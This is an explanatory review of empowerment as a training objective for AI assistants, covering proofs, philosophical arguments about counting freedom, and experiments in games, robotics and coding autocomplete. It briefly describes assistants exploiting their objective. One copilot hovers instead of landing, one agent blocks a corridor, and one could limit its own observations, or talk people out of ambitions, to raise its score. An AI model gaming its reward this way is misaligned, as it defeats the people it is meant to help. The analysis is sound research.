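The result needs three assumptions. First, the person is noisily rational, which means they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the reward they can expect after it. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best action. Second, every state is reachable. Third, the person's rewards are uniformly distributed over the states, so every way of dividing a fixed total reward among the states is equally likely.

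The proof has two main steps. The first is that the state far enough into the future depends only on what the person is generally trying to achieve, not on where they started or on any single action. Actions therefore can't carry more information about the distant future than about the person's reward function. The second step is that actions carry information about the reward function only if some are better for the person than others. If all actions were equally good, the person would choose at random, and their choices would reveal nothing. Myers and colleagues conclude that a person with high effective empowerment must be getting a high reward.

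Empowerment originally meant control, but the step about the distant future changes that meaning. With this step, a single action no longer affects the state that far ahead, and the two are related only because both depend on what the person wants.

The step about rewards has a gap. Myers and colleagues show that if the values of actions lie between 0 and 1, a person's choices can reveal at most (β/e)² nats. They then multiply β/e by the average value the person obtains before squaring. This gives a much tighter limit, but that limit does not hold in general. Suppose that β is 1 and that one of a thousand actions has value 1 while the rest have value 0. The person picks the valuable action 0.27% of the time, and their choices reveal about a thousandth of a nat about which action it is. The tighter limit would allow only about a millionth of a nat. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect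 some connection between empowerment and reward, but does not guarantee one.

Even a sound proof would establish only a minimum. An assistant that raised the guaranteed value from 0.3 to 0.5 might lower the actual value to the person from 0.9 to 0.6. Because J is an average over possible people, someone with unusual wants could also be worse off even if J rose.

The assumption about rewards also brings back the problem of the state description. Take a home with two states, kitchen and garden. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the probability that the kitchen is the person's favourite place is 1/2. If the designer also records which of nine flower beds the person is standing next to, the garden becomes nine states and that probability falls to 1/10. The "average person" whose reward the theorem protects now usually prefers the garden, though neither the home nor the person has changed.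 (The same applies to Turner's count of "most" reward functions, in which shutdown is one state and the alternative can be a thousand rooms.) Myers and colleagues note that their argument also works for other distributions of rewards, with a correction term that favours states people are more likely to value. But calculating that term requires knowledge of what people value, which the method was meant to do without.

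In real life, assuming that every state is reachable leaves out irreversible events such as death, extinction and broken promises, where it matters most whether an option is kept or lost. The assumption seems harmless in a game that restarts because losses there can be undone.

### The older dispute about counting freedom

Economists and philosophers were arguing about equal weights long before anyone built an assistant. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to compare sets of options by the freedom they offer. They started from three axioms:

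1. Any two sets that contain a single option offer equal freedom.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. If an option is in neither of two sets, adding it to both does not change which offers more freedom.

Each axiom looks reasonable, but together they allow only one ranking, by the number of options. For example, by the first axiom, a set with only tea offers as much freedom as a set with only a bus ride. Adding coffee to both keeps them equal, so "tea or coffee" offers as much freedom as "bus or coffee". In the same way, a set with only coffee equals one with only a train ride, and adding the bus to both makes "coffee or bus" equal to "train or bus". So "tea or coffee" offers as much freedom as "train or bus", and the same reasoning extends to sets of any size.

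Empowerment in a deterministic world ranks situations exactly as this counting rule does. Anyone who rejects the ranking has to reject one of the axioms. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". The third axiom is the easiest to doubt, because a blue car adds less freedom of choice for someone who already has a red car than for someone who has a train. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares counting with a rule based on the range that a set of options covers. That rule handles the car example, but someone has to choose the scale for measuring the range.

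Amartya Sen objected to counting options because it gives three dreadful options the same score as three excellent ones. He thought that a measure of freedom should not ignore what people have reason to prefer. In empowerment, the problem gets worse as trivial options multiply. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes a robot that can set up a person's surroundings in two ways. In one, the person has seven switches that do nothing useful, and the robot blocks all four goals the person might have. The person has three steps and can flip one switch or none at each, so there are 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits. In the other, the switches are frozen but the person can reach any of the four goals, so there are only 13 courses of events (four goals at three possible times, or no goal at all), or 3.7 bits. A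 robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and its preference for them would grow without limit as more were added.

Charles Taylor made a similar point about politics in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979). Traffic lights and a ban on worship both restrict what people do, but hardly anyone regards the lights as a serious loss of freedom. Taylor imagines a mischievous defence of communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had few traffic lights. Most Londoners did not worship in public, and those who did usually went once a week, but traffic lights stopped Londoners every day. If freedom were measured by the number of acts restricted, Albania might be the freer country. Taylor concludes that any use of the idea of freedom "requires a background conception of what is significant" (quoted in Askland, *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of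 Freedom*).

Ian Carter, whose physical measure of freedom Garnett largely defends, counts combinations of actions, which changes Taylor's calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains that a law with a penalty leaves people physically able to break it, but removes the combinations in which they break it and then do what the punishment prevents. Counting combinations also gives lasting restrictions more weight. Suppose a person chooses one of three activities on each of ten days, which allows 59,049 plans. If a red light rules out one activity on one day, 39,366 plans remain, a loss of 0.58 bits. If the state bans worship, one of the three activities, on all ten days, only 1,024 remain, a loss of 5.85 bits.

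This brings the count closer to most people's judgement, but only because the ban lasts longer. If the council closed a side street on all ten days, removing one of three routes to work, the loss would be 5.85 bits, the same as for the church.

### Do weights rescue the measure?

The designer could fix this by giving each outcome a weight and taking the logarithm of the total weight. If each lamp colour has a weight of 1/8 and each place in the flat has a weight of 1, the lamp room scores 0 bits and the flat scores 2, whether or not anyone records colour separately. Weights also solve the problem of the flower beds. If the nine beds share a fixed total weight, splitting the garden into beds doesn't change its score.

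But someone has to decide the garden's total, and people will disagree. A person who cannot speak and uses the lamp to signal to the neighbours would give every colour a full weight, which puts the lamp room back at 3 bits. The ranking now depends on the weights, which are judgements about what matters in a life.

*Goal Revelation* examines a more systematic version, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed in 2026. The designer lists goals that the person might have and, for each goal g, estimates the probability C(g) that the person would reach it if they tried. The person's power is then

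log₂ of the sum over g of C(g)^ζ

where ζ is at least 1. With the useful arrangement, all four goals are certain and the score is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With the useless switches the sum is zero and the score is minus infinity, so the robot makes the right choice. The exponent is another decision. One certain goal and two goals with even chances score the same at ζ = 1, but at ζ = 2 the certain goal wins. (Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1, because they prefer reliable success.)

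The list of goals matters more than the exponent. Heitzig and Potham's measure does not depend on what the goals are called, but the designer must still decide how to divide them. A designer who lists "a tidy room with the blinds up" and "a tidy room with the blinds down" as separate goals gives tidiness two entries where another designer would give it one. *Goal Revelation* acknowledges that a different list gives different numbers, and it does not examine goals outside the list. Listing goals is still better than counting every switch, because people can read the list and argue about it.

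Letting each person supply their own weights would avoid imposing the designer's. But people can adapt their desires to their circumstances, a problem familiar from arguments about liberty. If options counted only as far as someone wanted them, a slave who had learned to want only what he already had would count as perfectly free, and an assistant could raise a person's score by talking them out of their ambitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of negative liberty, the absence of outside obstacles, therefore count whatever a person might come to desire. The slave would then no longer count as free, but all the useless switches would count as options again.

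Taylor thinks that people can also be mistaken about what matters to them, for example when spite or irrational fear drives them. If so, good weights might have to overrule the person. Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know people's true interests can ignore what those people actually want. Askland replies to Taylor that a theory of political freedom can leave most of these questions to a separate account of personal freedom. The right to vote, for instance, need not depend on whether each voter has overcome self-deception. An assistant could similarly protect a fixed set of liberties without judging how people use them, although someone would still have to choose the set.

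Once the weights largely determine the total, it is fair to ask whether the designer needs a total. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls thought that claims about maximising liberty are really claims about particular liberties, which people select for the sake of other values. On that view, a designer should protect those particular liberties instead of computing a total. Carter disagrees, because he thinks freedom has some value apart from the value of any particular option. People do not know what they will want in ten years or which options will turn out to be useful, so they have a reason to want more of them.

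Salge and his co-authors make the same argument using the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. A designer cannot tell from this argument whether to record the colour of the lamp, and anyone who would rather have the corkscrew than eight more lamp colours has already given some outcomes more weight than others.

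## Assistants rewarded for a person's empowerment in games and simulations

Researchers have nevertheless built assistants that raise a person's empowerment without weighting the outcomes, and the assistants' behaviour gives some idea of how much the missing weights matter. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) propose empowerment as a substitute for the laws that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots in 1942. Under those laws, a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless doing so would break the first law, and must protect itself unless doing so would break either of the other two.

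Salge and Polani expect most people to agree with the sentiment behind these laws. But a robot that follows them has to know what "harm" means, and even lawyers argue about that. Salge and Polani therefore wanted rules that have a similar effect but don't require language.

### Three channels in place of three laws

Their version replaces each law with the capacity of a channel. For the first law, the channel runs from the person's actions to the person's senses, so its capacity is the person's empowerment. For the second, it runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. They call this capacity "transfer empowerment", and it is high when the person's actions reliably affect what happens to the robot. The third law becomes the robot's own empowerment, which drops to zero if the robot breaks down.

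In one of their simulations, a laser beam stops a person from crossing a room. The robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed, but it has no specific rule telling it to do so. When the person is close to the beam, their empowerment is highest with the robot in front of the laser, so the robot goes there and the person can get past. When the person is too far away to cross within the horizon, the robot has no reason to block the beam. Without a rule about personal space, it also avoids standing right next to the person, because it would be in their way.

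Transfer empowerment, which stands in for obedience, depends on how reliably the robot responds, not on which response goes with which action. A robot that always goes left when someone points right scores as well as one that goes right. Salge and Polani expect people to learn such patterns and use them as gestures. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* shows what can happen to someone who has not learned them. Suppose a person has one of two goals, and the controls deliver the intended one 90% of the time. If someone swaps the controls, the person never gets the intended goal, but the outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about which goal the person wanted.

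Someone also has to decide how to trade off the three quantities. A strict order would not work, because a robot can nearly always find another tiny gain in human empowerment and would never get to the other two. With a weighted sum, the results depend on the weights. Salge and Polani describe a companion character in a dungeon game that used such a sum. When enemies threatened both it and the player, it first saved itself while the player took minor damage, and then rescued the player. A companion guided only by its own empowerment would not follow the player into a narrow corridor, because corridors limit movement.

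Salge and Polani suspect that human empowerment alone would be enough if the horizon were long enough, since people with working, responsive robots have more options. They compare this long-term case to environmental laws, which restrict people now to prevent damage later. But they simulate only two or three steps ahead, and they recommend the method mainly for preventing immediate obstruction and injury. They also present the three quantities as secondary to a robot's main job, not as a complete ethics.

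### Assistance via Empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the idea into a training method called Assistance via Empowerment. The assistant's reward is

R = R_task + c · E_person

where E_person is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, R_task covers whatever else the designer wants, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts.

Most other assistants rely on goal inference: they estimate what the person wants and then help with that. Du and colleagues compare the two approaches using a robot that controls four doors. A person is heading for door C, but a robot using goal inference wrongly infers door B and opens only that one. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It does not open door A, which is too small for the person, or door D, which leads to the same place as C. The person also stays in charge,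 because the robot clears the way instead of carrying them to a destination.

Empowerment takes too long to compute while someone is playing, so Du and colleagues used a substitute in their experiments with people. Their program simulates random sequences of actions from the current state and takes the variance of the end states. This works well for a pendulum, since both quantities are highest when it is upright. But variance measures how far apart the end states are, not how many there are. Someone who can reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line has 1 bit of empowerment, while someone who can reach all eleven whole-number positions from 0 to 10 has 3.46 bits. Yet if the reachable positions are equally likely, the variance is 25 for the first person and 10 for the second.

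Variance also doesn't distinguish control from noise. Random gusts of wind would raise the variance of a drone's end positions but lower its pilot's empowerment. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes the noise is small and about the same everywhere.

#### Blocks on a grid

In their first experiment, a simulated person walked straight towards a goal on a grid, but heavy blocks were in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the goal was. In one set-up, two blocks trapped the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surrounded the person in the centre. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

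| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, true goal included | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, large set of candidates, true goal included or missing | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
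| Variance substitute | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference is the better method when the list of goals is short and correct, because it always succeeds and gets the person there faster. With a long or wrong list, it fails in up to half of the trials, while empowerment still always succeeds. (The step counts leave out failed trials, which flatters the methods that fail often.)

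These failures happen when the assistant puts a block on top of the true goal. The simulated person then just waits next to the block, so the assistant learns nothing more about the goal and never moves the block. A real person would probably object. Du and colleagues point out that the assistant could also switch to empowerment at that moment, since moving the block would give the person more options. The result therefore supports empowerment more as a fallback when an assistant is unsure of the goal than as a replacement for goal inference.

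#### A copilot for Lunar Lander

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very difficult. In this version, a copilot program shares the controls. It receives the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It overrides the player only when it rates the input clearly worse than the best action.

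Du and colleagues trained two kinds of copilot. Both received a reward for landing between the flags, and one also received a bonus for the variance of the craft's possible positions, so the experiment tests empowerment as an addition to a task reward. Even without the bonus, the landing reward encouraged a copilot to infer from the inputs where the player wanted to land.

They first paired the copilots with simulated pilots, each of which had a different weakness. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

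| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Never fires the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped three of the four pilots and made almost no difference to the fourth. It helped most with the pilot that made random mistakes, which makes sense because a steady craft gives a pilot time to correct them.

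Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, after 25 rounds of practice. Nobody told them how the copilots differed, and the order varied between players. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot. A difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001). This result is the best evidence in this line of work that the method can help real people.

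The objective that rewards control clearly improved the players' landings, but their ratings do not clearly show that they felt more in control. On a seven-point scale, they gave the empowerment copilot 4.7 for "sufficient control over the lander's movement" and the other copilot 3.6. This difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked (p = 0.175). The only rating difference that remained significant was for making parts of the task easier, at 6.4 versus 5.55. Players commented that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but left them with less control over the side thrusters.

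The coefficient c also matters a great deal. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and found that 0.001 worked best. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the craft never landed.

This is because the bonus comes at every step in the air, while the reward for landing comes only once. Suppose a landing is worth 100 points, hovering earns b points per step, and the copilot gives each step 99% of the weight of the one before. Hovering forever is then worth b/(1 − 0.99), or 100b points, so the copilot will land if b is less than 1 and stay in the air if b is more than 1. A craft on the ground has no more moves to make, so the bonus always discourages landing, which is the player's goal. Du and colleagues could find a suitable value of c because they knew players wanted to land.

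### Counting another agent's choices

An assistant that computes someone's empowerment needs to know what actions the person can take and to simulate their results. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn from observation alone. They call the agent that it helps the leader, and propose three measures of the leader's choice:

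- Discrete choice is the number of states that the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which gives less weight to unlikely states.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three depend on how the leader actually behaves. In a deterministic world, entropic choice is the same as effective empowerment.

They tested the first two measures on small grids where the leader wants an apple. On one grid, the assistant has to stand on a switch to keep a door open for the leader. On the other, the apple is at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the assistant only has to stay out of the way. When the weight on the future was high, the assistant did the right thing on both grids with a long horizon. With a short horizon, it stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader out, because dead ends offer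 few choices and the formula did not include the apple.

The same preference for keeping options open kept the spacecraft in the air. In both cases, the person or leader wants to reach a state with few further options, and the assistant prevents it.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the code from Du and colleagues on these grids, with every horizon from 1 to 12 steps. The assistant opened the door only with horizons of 2 to 5, and left the corridor free only with horizons of 1 and 2. Only a horizon of 2 worked on both grids, while the original code used 10. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the variance substitute caused the failures, because it partly measures the assistant's own freedom to move. Their own method did better, but also depended on the right settings.

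For larger games, the researchers used only immediate choice, which takes much less computation. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. An assistant that maximised the leader's immediate choice helped it collect about as many apples as an assistant that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, who caught it less often than when the assistants were trained on the leader's own reward. The researchers attribute this to the choice measure giving feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes mainly when someone catches it.

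They also tried a task that involves no movement. An assistant hands out three kinds of resource to two consumers with different tastes, without knowing what those tastes are. When it handed out resources at random, the consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34% of the time. Using the choice measures reduced this to between 7% and 8%, about the same as for an assistant that knew their tastes.

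These results are encouraging, but immediate choice is an odd thing to maximise, because it is highest when the leader has no preference between its actions. Suppose the leader has four actions and chooses each with probability proportional to exp(5Q), where Q is the action's value. If all four have value 0, it picks at random and has 2 bits of choice. If one has value 1 and the others 0, it picks the good one 98% of the time and has only 0.17 bits. An assistant that maximised immediate choice would therefore prefer the leader to have four worthless actions rather than three worthless actions and a good one.

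The measure worked in the foraging game because finishing one task there opens up the next. A leader waiting next to an apple for help has one sensible action, staying there. Once the assistant helps it collect the apple, it can go for any of the others. Many of the things people want, such as landing a spacecraft or settling in a house, do not open up new tasks in this way.

### Learning how much a person's actions matter

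Both earlier methods become impractical or unreliable in complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the 2024 paper with the theorem that links empowerment to reward, also introduced a method that learns to estimate effective empowerment from experience. It works as follows:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program records each state, both actions and the state at a random later moment.
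2. Three neural networks turn these records into lists of numbers, called representations. The first, φ, uses the current state and both actions. The second, φ′, uses the current state and the assistant's action but leaves out the person's. The third, ψ, uses the later state.
3. Training compares many recorded moments at once. It adjusts the networks so that φ and φ′ for each moment match the ψ of the state that really followed better than they match the later states from other moments. This is called a contrastive loss.
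4. After training, the match between φ and ψ shows how much likelier the later state is, given both actions, than it is in general. The match between φ′ and ψ shows the same without the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference:

 reward = (φ − φ′) · ψ ≈ log [P(later state | state, both actions) / P(later state | state, assistant's action)] + constant

5. The assistant learns to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. Since this changes what happens next, the program keeps recording and retraining.

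Suppose a person in a kitchen puts an onion in a pot. If this raises the probability of soup a minute later from 20% to 80%, and soup does follow, the reward is log₂(80/20), or 2 bits, leaving out the constant. If the onion leaves the probability at 20%, the reward is zero. Averaged over many moments, the reward is the mutual information between the person's actions and later states.

Because the method measures actual behaviour, it doesn't reward the assistant for options the person never uses, such as the switches that nobody flips. But it also gives no reward for helping someone who always does the same thing in a given state, however well things go, because φ′ can already predict what will follow and the person's action adds no information. The method works best with people whose behaviour varies, for instance because they have different goals on different days.

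Myers and colleagues first tested the method on the grid with blocks. With two blocks, it did about as well as the 2020 method but took longer to learn. With more blocks, it did much better than the 2020 method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. An assistant that considered only its immediate reward also did badly, so planning ahead seems to matter.

They then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate play stood in for the person. The table gives the average score in three kitchens.

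| Kitchen | 2024 method | Reward inference | 2020 method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The 2024 method had the highest score in all three kitchens. Its lead over reward inference, which estimates the person's reward from their behaviour, is weak evidence that it beats reward inference in general, because the version tested did worse than a random assistant in two of the kitchens. The more informative comparison is with the random assistant, which the 2024 method outscored by 21%, 40% and 32%.

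In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot would have produced soup sooner. The assistant followed the person's lead because this gave the person's choice of pot more influence on what happened next. Many people would like a helper that does this, but a customer waiting for soup might prefer one that works faster.

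Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people, who may behave differently from a program. The assistant also has to see the person's actions, which is easier in a game than in a home. If the assistant could limit what it observes, it might raise its reward without helping anyone.

### Robot studies from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the Lunar Lander experiment with another group of people or tried these methods on a physical robot. The review of empowerment assistants in *Goal Revelation* (November 2026) ends with the 2024 method. Other work has taken the idea in different directions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies it to language models, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies bystanders, whom the earlier experiments left out or treated as adversaries. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026)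 introduces Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure of power.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people steered a robot arm with a joystick and used a dial to set how much it helped. The more the robot pursued a goal by itself, the less the users felt in control. This supports one reason for using empowerment, the worry that goal-directed help can take control away from people. But the experiment didn't test an empowerment assistant, and the Lunar Lander ratings leave it unclear whether one would do better.

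Wrong guesses about a person's goal also cause problems outside the grid with blocks. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), users complained that one existing method "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The paper's new method infers goals better, and 11 of the 12 users preferred it to every alternative. The twelfth preferred to control the robot without help. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes another way to avoid explicit inference. Its copilot learns small corrections to the operator's commands, using a reward that combines a general term with a signal for completing the task. Empowerment therefore has more competition than it had in 2020, both from better goal inference and from other methods that avoid explicit inference.

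*AssistanceZero* (2025) shows what a fairer comparison could look like. Sixteen people each built the same structure in Minecraft four times: once alone, once with each of two AI assistants, and once with an expert human. Nobody told them which assistant they had. The assistant could not see the plan and had to learn the goal as the person built. Testing an empowerment assistant in the same way would show whether it helps people finish what they are building, in addition to keeping their options open.

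Finally, all these experiments measure how well people do while the assistant is helping. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) also uses Lunar Lander, but measures how well simulated students fly after the help stops. Its copilot steers them towards situations they can learn from, neither too easy nor too hard, and they landed more often by themselves than students trained with other copilots. A copilot that maximises empowerment isn't specifically rewarded for doing this. If it steadies the craft perfectly, the player has many options while the copilot is on, but may learn very little about flying.

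## Language models trained to empower programmers

The 2020 method simulated all the options open to a Lunar Lander player, who has only a handful of actions. That isn't possible for a programmer, who can type anything. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues, describes a way to avoid this simulation for text, using a coding assistant that suggests the next piece of a program as someone types. Ordinary assistants often suggest a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then spends time fixing because one part rests on a wrong assumption. The new assistant is supposed to write the obvious parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

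### How Empower chooses what to suggest

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. The method, called Empower, uses these probabilities to build training examples:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how probable each token after the cut was, given everything before it.
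3. Add up the surprise of these tokens, where a token with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. Keep the longest stretch whose total is below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch when it sees the text before the cut.

Suppose a program adds up the prices in a shopping basket, and the cut comes here:

```
total = 0
for price in prices:
```

The program's author went on to add each price and then check the total against a limit. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

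| Next piece of code | Probability | Total surprise so far |
|---|---|---|
| `total` | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| `+=` | 97% | 0.12 bits |
| `price` | 90% | 0.27 bits |
| `if` (on a new line) | 20% | 2.59 bits |
| `total >` | 50% | 3.59 bits |
| `100` | 2% | 9.24 bits |

Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.32 in their simulations, which requires the whole stretch of code to have a probability above 80%. In their study with people they used 4, which requires a probability above only 6%. At 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the addition and stop. At 4, it also learns to start a check on the total, so the programmer chooses the limit but not whether there should be one.

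### From empowerment to predictability

The connection to empowerment is an inequality. Let A be the programmer's next token and S the later text. The programmer's effective empowerment, given the text so far, is

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A|S) ≤ H(A)

A predictable token has low entropy and therefore low effective empowerment, so the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. Nobody knows the true entropy of a programmer's choices, so Empower estimates it from the probability that a language model assigns to the token the programmer actually wrote. Ellis and colleagues call this a rough approximation that works well in practice.

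The inequality supports only half of the method, because it shows that predictable tokens carry little empowerment but not that unpredictable ones carry much. Unpredictable tokens do carry much empowerment if the later state is the whole program text and nobody deletes anything, because anyone can then read the token off the text and H(A|S) is zero. But then a token's empowerment depends only on how unpredictable it is, so choosing between two variable names counts as much as an equally unpredictable choice between two algorithms. Similarly, an agent that records its own past actions gets credit for all of them.

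Replacing entropy with the surprise of one token also favours the majority. Suppose 90% of programmers would use one software library and 10% would use another. The entropy of that choice is 0.47 bits. The surprise is 0.15 bits if the programmer chose the popular library and 3.32 bits if not. With a threshold of 0.32 bits, training on programs by the first group teaches the assistant to write the popular library, and training on programs by the second group teaches it to stop. The first group's programs are nine times as common, so the assistant will mostly learn to suggest the popular library.

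The sum can also reach the threshold even when there is no decision to make. Twenty-two tokens with a probability of 99% each total 0.319 bits, and a 23rd takes the sum over 0.32.

### Simulated programmers

Empower is meant to learn from code that people wrote, but in these experiments language models wrote the code. The researchers had a large model attempt 4,138 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces and kept both its right and wrong solutions. The same model then played the programmer, and smaller models served as assistants. The untrained version of each assistant supplied the probabilities without seeing the problem.

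In each round, the assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to ten tokens. The evaluation used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the finished program passed every test. The fine-tuned assistant learned to write the next 20 tokens of a program, wherever the program was cut.

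| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned on 20 tokens | Best of all baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |

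Empower came first in all six rows, although its lead in the second is within the margin of error. The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average increase of 192% in success rate over a fine-tuned baseline. That is close to the gain in the first row alone (28.2 versus 9.7), where fine-tuning had made the assistant worse than the untrained model, which scored 17.0. Averaged over the three assistants, the gain over the fine-tuned baseline is about 98% with one simulated programmer and 117% with the other. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

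Empower also came first on a score that takes the programmer's effort into account. A correct program scores 0.999 to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written), and a wrong program scores zero. For example, a correct program that required the programmer to read 200 tokens and write 100 scores 0.93. The researchers gave writing more weight because they think writing code is usually harder than checking it.

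The tables have no score for a simulated programmer working alone, so it is unclear how much Empower's suggestions helped and how much they merely did less damage than the others. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can look better simply because the programmer rejects its suggestions and solves the problem unaided.

### Eighteen people and two assistants

In the human study, 18 participants each worked on one of two problems, simulating either a walk across a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. One was Empower, and the other was the same model without the Empower training, with its output cut off after 20 tokens. The researchers chose this baseline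 and the threshold of 4 after a pilot study.

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) thought they would enjoy using Empower more. If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable to Empower would occur about 1.5% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that most such people would prefer Empower, but the small sample leaves the size of that majority uncertain (95% confidence interval 52% to 94%). Eleven participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance.

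| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants accepted only 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of its rival's, which is the reported 31% relative difference. Because Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, the average participant accepted about 17 from Empower and 21 from its rival. The p-value for the difference in acceptance rates is 0.0002, about what one would get by treating all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent. But only 18 people judged them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

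Participants deleted less of Empower's text, but its suggestions were also about half as long. The study therefore can't show whether people liked having decisions left to them or just shorter, less frequent interruptions. A baseline that made equally short suggestions at random moments would have helped to separate the two. The study also does not report whether participants solved the problem faster or more often.

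Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report a similar change in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, using a method that does not involve empowerment. They trained the autocomplete model of the code editor Cursor on whether users accepted its suggestions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25 and making no suggestion scores 0, so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Empower has the advantage of needing no record of what users accepted. Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day, and few other developers have that much feedback.

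Both studies measure what users liked at the time, and a preference vote after 15 minutes can't rule out a later loss of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use language models in practice, warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment.

### When predictable code matters

Empower assumes that the predictable parts of a program matter less to its author, and there is some evidence for this. *EARL* (2025) examined code in Verilog, a language for designing circuits, and found that over 80% of tokens had entropy below 0.15. The most predictable tokens were almost all headers, lists of ports and white space, while the least predictable controlled the circuit's timing and logic.

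But predictable code can still be wrong. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that failing programs often show no sign of high uncertainty, and that their entropy largely overlaps with that of correct programs. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) points out that a single jump in entropy may be noise, so unpredictable code can be unimportant.

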